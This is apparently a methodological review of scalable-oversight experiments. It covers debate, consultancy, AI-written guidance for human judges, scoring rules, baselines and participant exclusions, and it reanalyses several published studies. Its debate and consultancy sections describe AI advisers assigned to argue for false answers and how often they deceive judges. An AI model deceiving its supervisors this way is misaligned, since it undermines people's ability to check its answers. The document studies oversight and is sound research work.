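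One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The judge gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised the probability. The judge then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the judges also received guidelines, a list of six questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating to check its answer. The first was about the exact meaning of the Lojban word for "cry".

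The three hypotheses predicted that judges who had the guidelines would get more questions right, put higher log-odds on the right answers at the end, and show a larger rise in log-odds between their first and final probabilities. A final answer of 50% counted as half right, whereas in the first experiment it had counted as wrong. The tests were two-sided, so they could also detect harm from the guidelines.

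| Measure | Judges | With guidelines | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions right | All 106 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| | First wave (67) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| | Second wave (39) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Final log-odds on the right answer | All 106 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| | First wave | 1.05 | 1.33 | 0.029 |
| | Second wave | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Rise in those log-odds | All 106 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
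| | First wave | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
| | Second wave | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

The three planned tests used all 106 judges, and none was significant. This null result is much more informative than the ones in the first experiment. The team had designed the study to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 48. The published figures imply that the guidelines' true effect on accuracy lies between a loss of about three points and a gain of about one. The results therefore rule out a benefit as large as the team was looking for, at least for guidelines like these.

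A secondary analysis in the plan did find harm from the guidelines. It used a mixed model, a regression on every individual answer that accounts for some judges and some questions having higher scores than others. Between their first and final probabilities, judges without guidelines raised their odds on the right answer by a factor of about 3.2, and judges with guidelines by a factor of about 2.7 (p = 0.010).

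The third primary test and the mixed model compare almost the same thing, and their estimates of the harm nearly agree, at 0.17 and 0.16 in log-odds. Their p-values differ because the primary test reduces each judge to one number, their average rise, and compares the two groups of judges, while the mixed model uses 48 questions from each judge. The team's published equation lets every judge start from a different level but assumes that judges in the same group all improve by the same amount, when in fact they varied considerably. The model therefore treats the 48 answers of one unusually stubborn judge as separate pieces of evidence about the guidelines. Its standard error is 0.06, while the spread between judges implies about 0.09.

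Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, recommends adding random slopes to a model like this one, which would let the improvement vary from judge to judge. Without them, the p-value of 0.010 is probably too small. Two further planned models also showed harm, but they appear to have the same structure and so add little independent support. The guidelines may have done slight harm, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The plan was useful because it named the simpler tests as primary, so the team could not make the mixed model the primary analysis after it produced the only significant result.

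The results for each wave also need careful interpretation. The team planned two recruitment waves for logistical reasons and labelled its separate analyses of them exploratory. In the first wave, the guidelines significantly worsened all three measures. These results are not independent, because all three measures depend on the same final probabilities. If the guidelines group happened to include a few weak judges, all three would fall at once.

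The second wave showed no harm, but it had only 39 judges, too few to contradict the first. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the waves on either log-odds measure. That isn't enough evidence to conclude that the harm was real in the first wave and then disappeared, so the combined result is still the best estimate.

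### The deviations

*When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) recommends judging a deviation by how it affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, meaning the test's ability to expose a false hypothesis. A change can improve validity while making the test less severe, especially if the results prompted the change.

The first deviation corrected a statistical mistake. The plan for the first experiment specified a random effect for judges nested within protocol, although protocol (whether the judge saw both arguments) was also a fixed effect in nearly all the models. The models would have had to estimate the effect of the arguments twice, once as the quantity of interest and once as random variation. The team replaced this with separate random effects for judges and questions. Anyone could have found the mistake by reading the formula, so correcting it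 gave the researchers little room to steer the result. They also report that the correction didn't meaningfully change any outcome, so disclosing it is enough.

Some of the planned models also couldn't be fitted properly. They included judges' numeracy, their score on a reasoning test, the topic and the bonus condition, as well as the random effects, and each judge had answered only four questions. The software never reached a stable solution for hypotheses 2 and 7, and for hypotheses 1 and 6 it reached one with a warning that the model was too complicated for the data. The team added simpler models without the extra terms and reported both versions wherever both existed, and the two versions led to the same conclusion each time.

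Hypotheses 2 and 7 are the exceptions, because only the simpler model produced a result for them. That model treats a judge's answers before and after the chat as unrelated, which can make a result look more or less certain than it is. Disclosing the problem doesn't replace the missing analyses. The plan for the second experiment specified when to fall back on a simpler model.

Recruitment for the first experiment changed too. The team originally wanted judges who had taken a reasoning test and had no professional experience in law or medicine and no knowledge of Lojban. It ran a 20-person pilot under these rules, but too many of the original test-takers had dropped out. It then admitted any British Prolific user who had a computer and an approval rating of at least 97% and who had not taken part in the pilot. The plan allowed this change if too few people signed up.

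Random assignment means that the wider pool couldn't systematically favour either group of judges. The wider pool could have affected the comparison with GPT-3.5, since a nurse or a lawyer might know answers that the model got wrong. But that would have helped the judges, who still did worse than the model. Their initial accuracy was 55%, so few can have been experts. The new judges also took their reasoning tests after the main task, when tiredness or frustration might have influenced their scores. The planned statistical models used two of these scores as control variables, but neither predicted the results, and the simpler models left them out. Disclosure is therefore enough for this change as well.

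For the second experiment, the team planned waves of 70 and 36 judges. Only 67 finished the first wave, so the team recruited 39 for the second and kept the total at 106. Dropouts can bias an experiment if more people leave one group than the other, for instance because they find the guidelines tedious, but three people are too few to make much difference.

The change in pay is more troublesome. First-wave judges received $840 for completing all 48 questions, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. Second-wave judges received $860, plus $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions, for a bonus of up to $675. The team made the change because it saw deficiencies in the instructions and incentives. The team doesn't say whether it had already compared the two groups' results.

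Each wave had its own randomly assigned control group, so the new pay couldn't create a false difference within a wave. But it changes the meaning of the combined result, which now averages two different experiments. If the researchers had already seen the harm in the first wave, the change could also have influenced whether the combined result was significant. Disclosing the change lets readers inspect the waves separately, but they still can't tell whether money, instructions or chance explains the difference between them.

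The instructions changed at the same time. First-wave judges who finished early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in the AI's answer, while second-wave judges could stop early or continue for longer. The team counted only the new pay as an explicit deviation from the plan. The number of deviations a study reports therefore depends partly on how specific its plan was.

Finally, the team added ten judges who researched the questions without any AI help. The plan had not mentioned this group, and the team didn't assign people to it at random. The three planned tests leave the group out, so it can't bias them. These judges were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had GPT-4's answers. This is only weak evidence that the adviser added nothing, because with ten judges the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Two of the ten scored higher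 than all 106 judges in the main experiment, and two scored lower than 98% of those judges. The team disclosed the group's origin and called the comparison exploratory, which is enough as long as nobody treats it as a fourth result of the experiment.

### What the plan could and could not prevent

After 67 judges, Recchia and colleagues had three significant results in the same direction. Without a plan, they could have stopped there and reported that AI-written guidance makes human supervisors worse, and readers could not have known that 39 more judges might have changed the answer. Because the plan called for 106 judges, the first wave was an incomplete experiment.

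The plan also kept the gain on the model's wrong answers from becoming the main finding of the first experiment. The abstract of the extended version still mentions the gain, right after reporting no overall advantage, and doesn't call it exploratory. The conference version omits both the gain and the fact that the team had preregistered the first experiment, so its readers miss the most promising result and most of the information they would need to judge it.

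The paper's title comes from a finding that no hypothesis in the second plan covered. After researching a question online, judges in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Some of the judges' written explanations support this interpretation. One judge, who had found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

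Another explanation is that search results mislead most people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning whether judges see the AI's answer before they do their research. The planned comparison couldn't separate them because both groups saw the answer first. A comparison with the ten unassisted judges couldn't either, because they were too few and weren't randomly assigned. The results section labels the analysis exploratory, but the title doesn't, so someone who has read only the title and knows the study was preregistered might easily assume that confirmation bias was the hypothesis it tested.

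The plan also could not ensure that the guidelines were good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that 39% of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, as would 55% of those it had marked as high priority. The null result therefore applies to guidance of middling quality. Reviewers of a registered report could have asked the team to improve the guidelines, or to add a group that did its research before seeing the AI's answer, while there was still time.

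## Choosing the measure of accuracy

Recchia and colleagues counted a final answer of exactly 50% as wrong in their first experiment and as half right in their second. Both rules are defensible. A claim such as "judges were more accurate after a debate" does not show how researchers scored the answers, whether they measured the final answer or the improvement on an earlier one, whether they included every question, or what they compared the debate with.

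### Scoring a single answer

Let *p* be the probability that a judge finally gives to the correct answer. The simplest measure counts the answers for which *p* is above 50%:

accuracy = (answers above 50%) ÷ (all answers)

Scoring each judgment as right or wrong matches a supervisor's eventual decision to accept or reject an answer, but it treats a judge who is 51% sure the same as one who is 99% sure.

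An answer of exactly 50% needs its own rule. The team can give it a score of *c*, which is usually 0 or ½:

accuracy = (answers above 50% + *c* × answers at exactly 50%) ÷ (all answers)

Suppose that 100 debates leave 70 judges right, 20 wrong and 10 undecided, while 100 consultancies leave 73 right and 27 wrong. If undecided judges score zero, consultancy scores higher, by 73% to 70%. If they score half a mark, debate scores higher, by 75% to 73%. Half a mark seems fairer, because a guess earns that on average and a zero penalizes a method when its judges admit they are unsure.

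The rule matters most for answers that judges give before they have any help. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who had not read the story began with a probability between 45% and 55%. If many of them chose exactly 50%, their initial accuracy would depend heavily on *c*, and so would any gain measured from it. Rahman and colleagues avoided the problem by making judges choose "true" or "false" and rate their confidence separately, although this forces some unsure judges to guess.

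Log-odds take confidence into account. The team clamps extreme probabilities and then averages ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) over all answers, where *p* is the probability the judge put on the correct answer. The average rises when a judge moves from 55% to 90% on the correct answer, a change the 50% cut-off misses. But average log-odds and accuracy can rank two groups differently. If three judges each put 60% on the correct answer, all three are right and their average log-odds is 0.41. If three other judges are certain and one of them is wrong, only two of the three are right, but their average is 1.53 with clamping at 1% and 99%. Clamping at 0.1% and 99.9% would raise that average to 2.3 without any change in the judges' beliefs.

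Log-odds also reward exaggeration. A judge who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right can expect a higher score by claiming 99% than by reporting 60%. Michael and colleagues used a score that removes this incentive:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the session)

A judge who immediately puts 100% on the right answer scores 0, and one who says 50% and stops scores −1. Confident mistakes score far lower. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. Consultancies were longer, but that accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.35 gap, so most of it comes from the probabilities judges gave. Accuracy and the score both favour debate here, but only accuracy shows consultancy doing better than guessing. Judges chose the right answer in 74% of the consultancies, but their average score would have been higher if they had said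 50% and stopped at once.

### Final answers and gains

When judges answer both before and after the AI's help, the team can compare methods on final accuracy or on the gain:

gain = final accuracy − first accuracy

Rahman and colleagues published enough information for readers to calculate both measures. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19.

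| Judges | Debate, first → final | Consultancy, first → final | Gap in final accuracy | Gap in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points | 8 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points | 2 points |

The two gaps differ by exactly the debate judges' initial lead. That lead hardly matters for the mainstream judges. For the sceptical judges, it accounts for more than half of debate's apparent advantage, which was not statistically significant even on final accuracy (p = 0.2).

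Final accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants to know how often people would be right if they used a method. The gain is the change in accuracy from their first answers to their final ones. If researchers assign judges and questions to methods at random, any difference at the start is due to chance, and comparing methods on either measure estimates the same difference. Here the debate judges were a selected subset of the consultancy judges, so they may have started ahead because they were better at the task. That is a reason to look at the gains, though subtracting initial accuracy can't remove every difference between the groups.

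Gains from the first answer to the final one can be a noisier measure than final accuracy, because they include the luck in both answers. They are more precise only when the correlation between the two answers is above about 0.5. Correlations calculated from the published percentages are roughly 0.4 for the debates and 0.2 for the consultancies. If we treat every session as independent, the p-value is about 0.002 for the difference in final accuracy and about 0.03 for the difference in gains. Both are probably too small, since each judge completed several sessions. A regression that predicts the final answer from the method and the first answer would usually be more precise than either comparison, and a team can specify it in advance.

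The gains also show that the abstract by Rahman and colleagues is misleading. It describes the 15.2 and 4.7 points as improvements in judges' accuracy, with the larger one for mainstream judges, but they are gaps between the two methods. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by seven points, while consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptical judges' accuracy by five. The gap was therefore larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, not because debate helped them more.

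Splitting the gain into wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned is even more informative. By the published figures, debate corrected 74 of the 165 answers that were wrong at the start, and consultancy corrected 79 of 173, about 45% for both. But judges abandoned 43 of 283 initially right answers after debate and 85 of 275 after consultancy, which accounts for debate's whole advantage. If the team had chosen the share of errors corrected as its primary outcome, it would have found almost no difference between the methods.

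### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

Some researchers measure accuracy only on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Overall accuracy combines it with accuracy on the other questions:

overall accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*

Here *a* is the share of questions on which the AI argues for the right answer, *R* is the judges' accuracy on those questions, and *W* is their accuracy on the rest. A team that reports *W* should report *R* too, because a judge who rejected everything the AI said would have a perfect *W* and an *R* of zero.

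In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, *R* was 84% and *W* was 37%. Their consultant argued for the right answer about half the time, which gives the overall accuracy of 60%. If *R* and *W* stayed the same, judges would be 70% accurate with a consultant that was right in about 70% of sessions, the same as with debate, and 79% accurate with one that was right in 90%. *R* and *W* would probably change, because a model tends to be wrong on harder questions and judges trust an adviser more when they expect it to be right. Still, debate's ten-point advantage depends on a consultant that was wrong half the time by design.

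In every debate, one AI is right and the other is wrong, so *W* has no obvious meaning. Kenton and colleagues, who used LLM judges, solved this with open debate. They asked the model a question directly and assigned one debater, the protagonist, to defend the model's answer. *W* is then the judge's accuracy when the protagonist is wrong. Judges did a little worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, and much better when it had chosen incorrectly. Which method is more accurate overall therefore depends on *a*.

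The plan also has to define what counts as the AI's answer, because a model can give a different answer in conversation, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

### The comparator in debate experiments

Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023, but developed their consultancy baseline only in June and added AI debaters in July. All the consultancies and AI debates therefore came later and involved a somewhat different mix of judges. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value for debate's ten-point advantage rose from 0.04 to 0.0487. They described the timing openly, and it doesn't suggest that they chose the baseline to favor debate. But they introduced it after four months of data collection, and a preregistered plan would have settled that choice beforehand.

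Their results also show that the difficulty of a baseline depends on the adviser. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the team detected no difference. GPT-4 was worse at deception, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Debate can therefore compare better with consultancy as advisers get better at deception, even if judges are no more accurate in debates.

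Khan and colleagues (2024) found this trend with AI advisers, where judges' accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, and human judges of debates reached up to 88%. Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that Khan and colleagues' LLM judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which may explain part of the trend. Michael and others later trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was again the only method in which judges became significantly more accurate as the AI grew stronger.

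Even the formula for consultancy accuracy involves a choice. Khan and colleagues assigned answers to consultants at random for each judgment, so some of their 21 human judges met more honest consultants than others. To correct for this, they averaged each judge's accuracy in the two cases:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when it is wrong)

Rahman and colleagues used the plain percentage of correct judgments instead. In 119 of the 227 consultancy sessions with mainstream judges, the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Giving equal weight to sessions with right and wrong consultants raises these judges' consultancy accuracy from 55.9% to 57.3% and cuts debate's advantage from 15.2 percentage points to 13.8.

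The most systematic evidence on baselines comes from Kenton and colleagues, who compared methods on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Some tasks were about an article that only the debaters could read, while others tested subjects such as mathematics and logic and gave everyone the same information.

| Comparison | Result with LLM judges |
|---|---|
| Debate against assigned consultancy | Debate better on every task |
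| Debate against the judge alone, without the article | Debate better on the article tasks, with mixed results and at most a small advantage elsewhere |
| Debate against the judge alone, with the article | Debate not better |
| Open debate against open consultancy | Open debate slightly worse when the model is right, much better when it is wrong |

A team could use the same data to report truthfully that debate always helps or that it rarely does. Human judges may respond differently, but this pattern is a good reason to distrust a study that reports only the more favorable comparison.

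In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to comparing debate with assigned consultancy. They argue that when debate wins, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Using open consultancy instead creates the opposite problem. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Since current models usually pick the right answer, OpenTrust would beat most methods that rely on a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

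They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = ln(*p* for a true answer) − ln(*p* for a false answer)

In this formula, *p* is the probability the judge gives whichever answer the AI defends. If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the truth and the lie equally. The measure needs no assumption about how often the AI is right.

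The consultancies in the COVID-19 study come close to that example. Judges sided with 84% of the consultants who argued for the truth and 63% of those who argued for a falsehood. If these shares stand in for the judges' probabilities, the difference between their logarithms is again 0.29, while the debates score about 0.85. Debate's advantage looks much larger on this measure than on accuracy, because this measure counts the reward that a successful lie would earn.

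Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics questions with a single LLM judge. Debate had the highest score, and consultancy scored lower than giving the judge no help. The experiment is too small to settle how the methods compare, and it relies on current models to imitate a dishonest AI when told to. Their criticism of the baseline holds without these results. But the new measure assesses whether training with a method would reward honesty, so researchers who want to know how often supervisors will be right still need to measure accuracy.

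Another baseline, double consultancy, more directly addresses the complaint about hearing both sides. The judge reads separate arguments for each answer, but the advisers don't reply to each other. If debate beats double consultancy, that shows that rebuttal helps. According to Recchia and colleagues, the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it the strongest of their baselines.

### Comparing the team with its members

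In sandwiching experiments, a person works with a model, and the natural question is whether the pair does better than either could alone:

gain from teamwork = team accuracy − the higher of human accuracy and model accuracy

Requiring people working with AI to do better than either the person or the AI alone is a demanding standard. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In their own first experiment, judges also did worse than the model.

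Bowman and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Their participants answered four-option questions with the help of a chat model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and others from QuALITY, a reading test. For the QuALITY questions, participants had only five minutes to consult a story of about 5,000 words. The team dropped one unusually strong participant from each task, which left four.

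| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved examples | 61.9% | Not tested |
| Model, using the best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, people working with the model scored 18 points higher than the model asked directly, but only 10 points higher than the model at its best. Bowman and colleagues used the smaller figure in their summary, which was the fairer choice. They also reported that help from the model raised people's accuracy by up to 36 points. That figure compares the weighted votes of all four participants on QuALITY, which were 86% accurate with the model and 50% without it. Individuals gained 28 points on the same task.

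Each human result is based on 100 questions, with different questions for the assisted and unassisted conditions, while the model's results cover the full sets. A score based on 100 questions can easily be off by several points, but a ten-point advantage on both tasks is still fairly good evidence that the pairs did better than the model.

It is less clear why the participants did better. They wrote that they had cross-examined the model, asked for individual facts before the full answer, and reset the conversation to look for contradictions. Bowman and colleagues thought such strategies had helped. If so, the experiment is encouraging for scalable oversight, because people could use the same skills on models that know more than they do.

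Recchia and colleagues obtained the original data and a replication data set from the same team, and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU results, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. They found that participants sent more messages on average in conversations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a right one (5.6 versus 4.5 in the original data, and 5.8 versus 3.6 in the replication). On QuALITY, neither data set showed a relationship between conversation length and accuracy.

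The table gives this explanation some support. If people guess among four options when they don't know an answer, a score of 57.2% implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they instead defer to the model on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, they would score 43% + 57% × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what the pairs achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, five points below the actual result. The calculation assumes that people recognize what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. Both assumptions are generous, so people may have needed some further skill to reach 75%.

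The reanalysis was exploratory, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. For each data set, they ran five tests of whether longer or repeated conversations were associated with wrong answers. In the original MMLU data, four of the five tests had p-values below 0.05, but none was below 0.01, the threshold after correcting for five tests. In the replication data, three were below 0.01. The replication would properly test the pattern if the team had settled on the analysis using the first data set before looking at the second, but they don't describe doing so.

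More data would not solve another problem, which is that participants chose how long their conversations were. People ask more questions when a problem is hard, and they are more likely to get hard problems wrong, even if every question they ask helps them. The pattern therefore fits two explanations: people deferred to the model when unsure, or cross-examination works and people save it for difficult cases. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign message limits, or ask participants before each conversation whether they already know the answer. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to treat the MMLU result as showing that people and models knew different things. It is weak evidence that people can supervise a model that knows everything they know.

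### What the plan has to fix

The plan should name one primary outcome, described precisely enough that two analysts would calculate the same number. For example, it could replace "judge accuracy" with "the share of final answers with more than 50% on the correct option, counting exactly 50% as half right, averaged first within each judge and then across judges". If the outcome is the gain from first to final answer, the plan should also include the formula for scoring the first answer. If the team cares most about the AI's mistakes, the plan should define a mistake and specify how many the experiment will include, because the power of the test depends on that number.

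The plan should also name one comparator and the settings that make it easy or hard to beat. For assigned consultancy, these are the share of cases in which the consultant is assigned a wrong answer and the weight each case receives. For the model alone, they include the prompt, which changed the result by eight points on both tasks above. If the comparator is the better of human and model, the team may not know which is better until it has the data. The plan can require the pair to beat both, each at the 5% threshold. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim of success would require the pair to pass the test against the stronger of the two.

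Other measures and comparators can remain in the study as secondary tests, but five measures and five comparators make 25 tests. Dividing the 5% threshold among them leaves 0.2% for each, and few experiments with human judges have enough statistical power for that. It is usually better to select two or three secondary tests and treat the rest as exploratory.

Holm's method is a less strict correction than simple division. The team sorts its p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the COVID-19 study, the rough p-values were 0.002 for final accuracy and 0.027 for gains. With simple division, both would have to be below 0.025, so the difference in gains would narrowly fail. With Holm's method, the second only has to be below 0.05, so both pass. Both corrections are legitimate,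 so the plan has to name the one the team will use.

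## Deciding which judges and judgments count

After choosing a score, a team has to decide whose answers to score. Some participants fail attention checks, rush through the task, leave halfway or already know the subject, and most teams drop some of them. Papers often call this "quality filtering", which can cover screening people before they enter, removing judges for inattention, removing single judgments, and losing people who quit.

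Screening determines which people the results apply to. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people answer questions about a story more accurately when they can read a short argument for each answer. The researchers gave 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a reading test with a pass mark of 90%. Of the 249 who passed, 194 became judges. A test like this can't bias the comparison between methods, because everyone takes it before seeing any of them.

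Checks for inattention usually come later. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people a debate or a consultancy about a scientific development, such as exascale computing, and then asked them an uncontroversial question about the subject. They dropped people who got it wrong or finished the task quickly.

A team can also keep a judge but drop some of their answers. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments to the earlier design, let judges abstain, and left the abstentions out of their main test of accuracy. Some judges drop out on their own, and a long or tedious method will probably lose more of them.

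Randomly assigning judges to methods makes the groups alike on average at the start. Removing judges for something they did after assignment can make the groups differ, because the method may have influenced what they did. This applies to late attention checks, speed limits, dropped judgments and judges who quit.

### How a speed limit can create a difference

Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and 200 judges use each, giving one answer apiece. In each group, 160 judges read carefully and are right 75% of the time, while 40 click through and guess. Each group therefore gets 140 answers right, or 70%.

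The team now drops everyone who finished in under four minutes. The consultancy is short, so the rule removes all 40 of its guessers. The debate has more pages to click through, so the rule removes only ten of its guessers. Consultancy now seems four points better than debate.

The same rule can have the opposite effect. Suppose the 40 fast judges in each group are fast because they already know the answer, while the other 160 are right 62.5% of the time. Accuracy is again 70% in both groups, but the rule now makes debate look six points better.

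| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Judges dropped for speed | 10 | 40 |
| Result if the fast judges were guessing | 135 of 190 (71%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Result if the fast judges knew the answer | 130 of 190 (68%) | 100 of 160 (62.5%) |

Recruiting more people makes the problem worse. With 2,000 judges in each group, the false four-point gap would typically have a p-value of about 0.01. Preregistering the four-minute limit wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from the rule itself. It would only prevent the team from also trying limits of three and five minutes.

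The simplest remedy is to check judges' attention before assigning them to a method. Another is to include everyone in the main analysis, which medical researchers call analysis by intention to treat. Including judges who guess dilutes real effects, but this is usually a smaller problem than creating a false effect. If a fifth of the judges guess, a true ten-point gap among the careful ones shrinks to eight.

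If a team drops people, it should report how many it dropped from each group, so readers can work out how much the exclusions might matter. In the example, counting all 40 missing judges as wrong gives the lowest possible accuracy for consultancy, and counting them all as right gives the highest. Doing the same for debate shows that the true difference could be anything from 12.5 points in favour of debate to 12.5 points against it.

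### The rules that studies have used

| Study | Criterion | When the team applied it | Losses | Did the rule come before the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Reading test | Before entry | 151 of 400 | Yes |
| | Under 60% on at least five catch trials | During the study | 6.2% of workers, with no split by condition | It was in force during data collection |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Top half by accuracy in a pilot | Before the main task | 16 of 32 | Yes, for the main task |
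| | No abstentions in the accuracy test | During analysis | 7–8% of answers under one bonus scheme, 20–26% under another | Not stated |
| Bowman and colleagues | Far more accurate than the others without the model | After the data were in | One of five people on each task | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Questions that need only a sentence or two of the story | During analysis | Not reported | The question labels did |
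| Khan and colleagues | Agreement with other judges and quality of explanations | After a test phase | 9 of 30 | Yes, for the main study |
| Rahman and colleagues | Incomplete or abnormally short sessions | After the sessions | Not reported | Not stated |
| | Thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasons | Between consultancy and debate | 17 of 68, all missing from debate | No, for consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Failed attention check or short completion time | After data collection | About 183 of 690, with no split by condition | Not stated |

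None of these teams reports how many judges or sessions its attention and speed rules removed under each method, which is the figure readers most need.

The omission matters most for Carro and colleagues, who dropped about 27% of the people they recruited. Their attention check was about the subject under discussion, and judges who had read two debaters had seen different text from those who had questioned one consultant, so equally attentive people might have failed at different rates. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate condition, which could have affected how patient people were. After exclusions, 80 consultancy judges and 92 debate judges remained, and their final accuracy differed by nine points. Exclusions on this scale could have widened or narrowed that gap.

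The team also removed some people at random to balance judges who began with a correct general belief about the topic against those who began with a wrong one. Random removal within a group does no harm beyond wasting data, but it didn't balance every group. The consultancy group still had 48 judges with the correct belief and 32 with the wrong one. Weighting the two kinds of judge equally would have balanced them without discarding anybody. The sizes of the five groups, some of them worked out from published percentages, add up to 493, 14 fewer than the 507 the team reports.

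In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues mixed in catch trials, easy questions that any attentive worker should get right. Workers who did badly on them lost access to further tasks. But the trials differed by condition. People who saw only the story got questions they could answer by searching the text, while people who saw arguments or quotations got a wrong answer paired with material from an unrelated question. If one version was harder, workers in that condition were more likely to lose access. A worker with an 89% chance of passing each trial has about a 1% chance of falling below the threshold for keeping access after five trials. With a 75% chance of passing each trial, the risk is about 10%. The bias was probably small, because few workers lost access and each worker rotated through the conditions.

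The team handled slow judges better. If a worker had not chosen an answer when time ran out, they counted that as a wrong answer. Workers who had only the story took longest, with a median of 69 seconds against 54 to 57 for the others, so dropping unfinished answers would probably have made that condition's results look better.

### Dropping single judgments

Abstentions show how much a rule about single answers can matter. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues used two bonus schemes. One made it worthwhile to abstain below 60% certainty, and the other below 75%. Among judges who saw the story and quotations but no arguments, the second round of answers came out like this:

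| Bonus scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions | Accuracy with abstentions as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% | 75% |
| Abstain below 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% | 67% |

The ranking of the two schemes depends on how abstentions are counted. Across the whole experiment, the team reported that the scheme had no significant effect on accuracy when they excluded abstentions and a significant effect when they counted them as wrong. Both choices are reasonable, since an abstention is useful to a supervisor who can pass the question to someone else but a problem for one who can't.

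Removing faulty questions can bias a comparison even when the reason for removing them seems sound. Michael and colleagues reviewed every debate and consultancy between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. The published percentages imply that three of the 24 failed debates and one of the 25 failed consultancies involved a bad question, such as one with a false premise. The team kept these sessions. Dropping them would have widened debate's lead and lowered the p-value from 0.043 to about 0.025, but it would have been unfair because nobody had searched for bad questions among the sessions that judges got right. A team that wants to remove faulty questions should have someone check every question without seeing the judges' answers.

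The filter the team did use avoids this problem. It left out questions that earlier readers had marked as answerable from a sentence or two of the story. Those readers had no part in the debates, so the judges' behaviour can't have influenced their choices.

### From 650 candidates to 448 sessions

Rahman and colleagues needed judges with firm views about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people through Prolific and shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, while aiming for demographic balance. They then filtered for completion time and thoroughness, which left 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. This screening makes the judges unusually diligent, so their accuracy may not carry over to ordinary people, but it affects both methods equally.

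All 68 then judged consultancies. The team removed incomplete sessions and those with "abnormally short completion times", without reporting the cutoff or the number removed. That left 448 sessions, an average of 6.6 per person.

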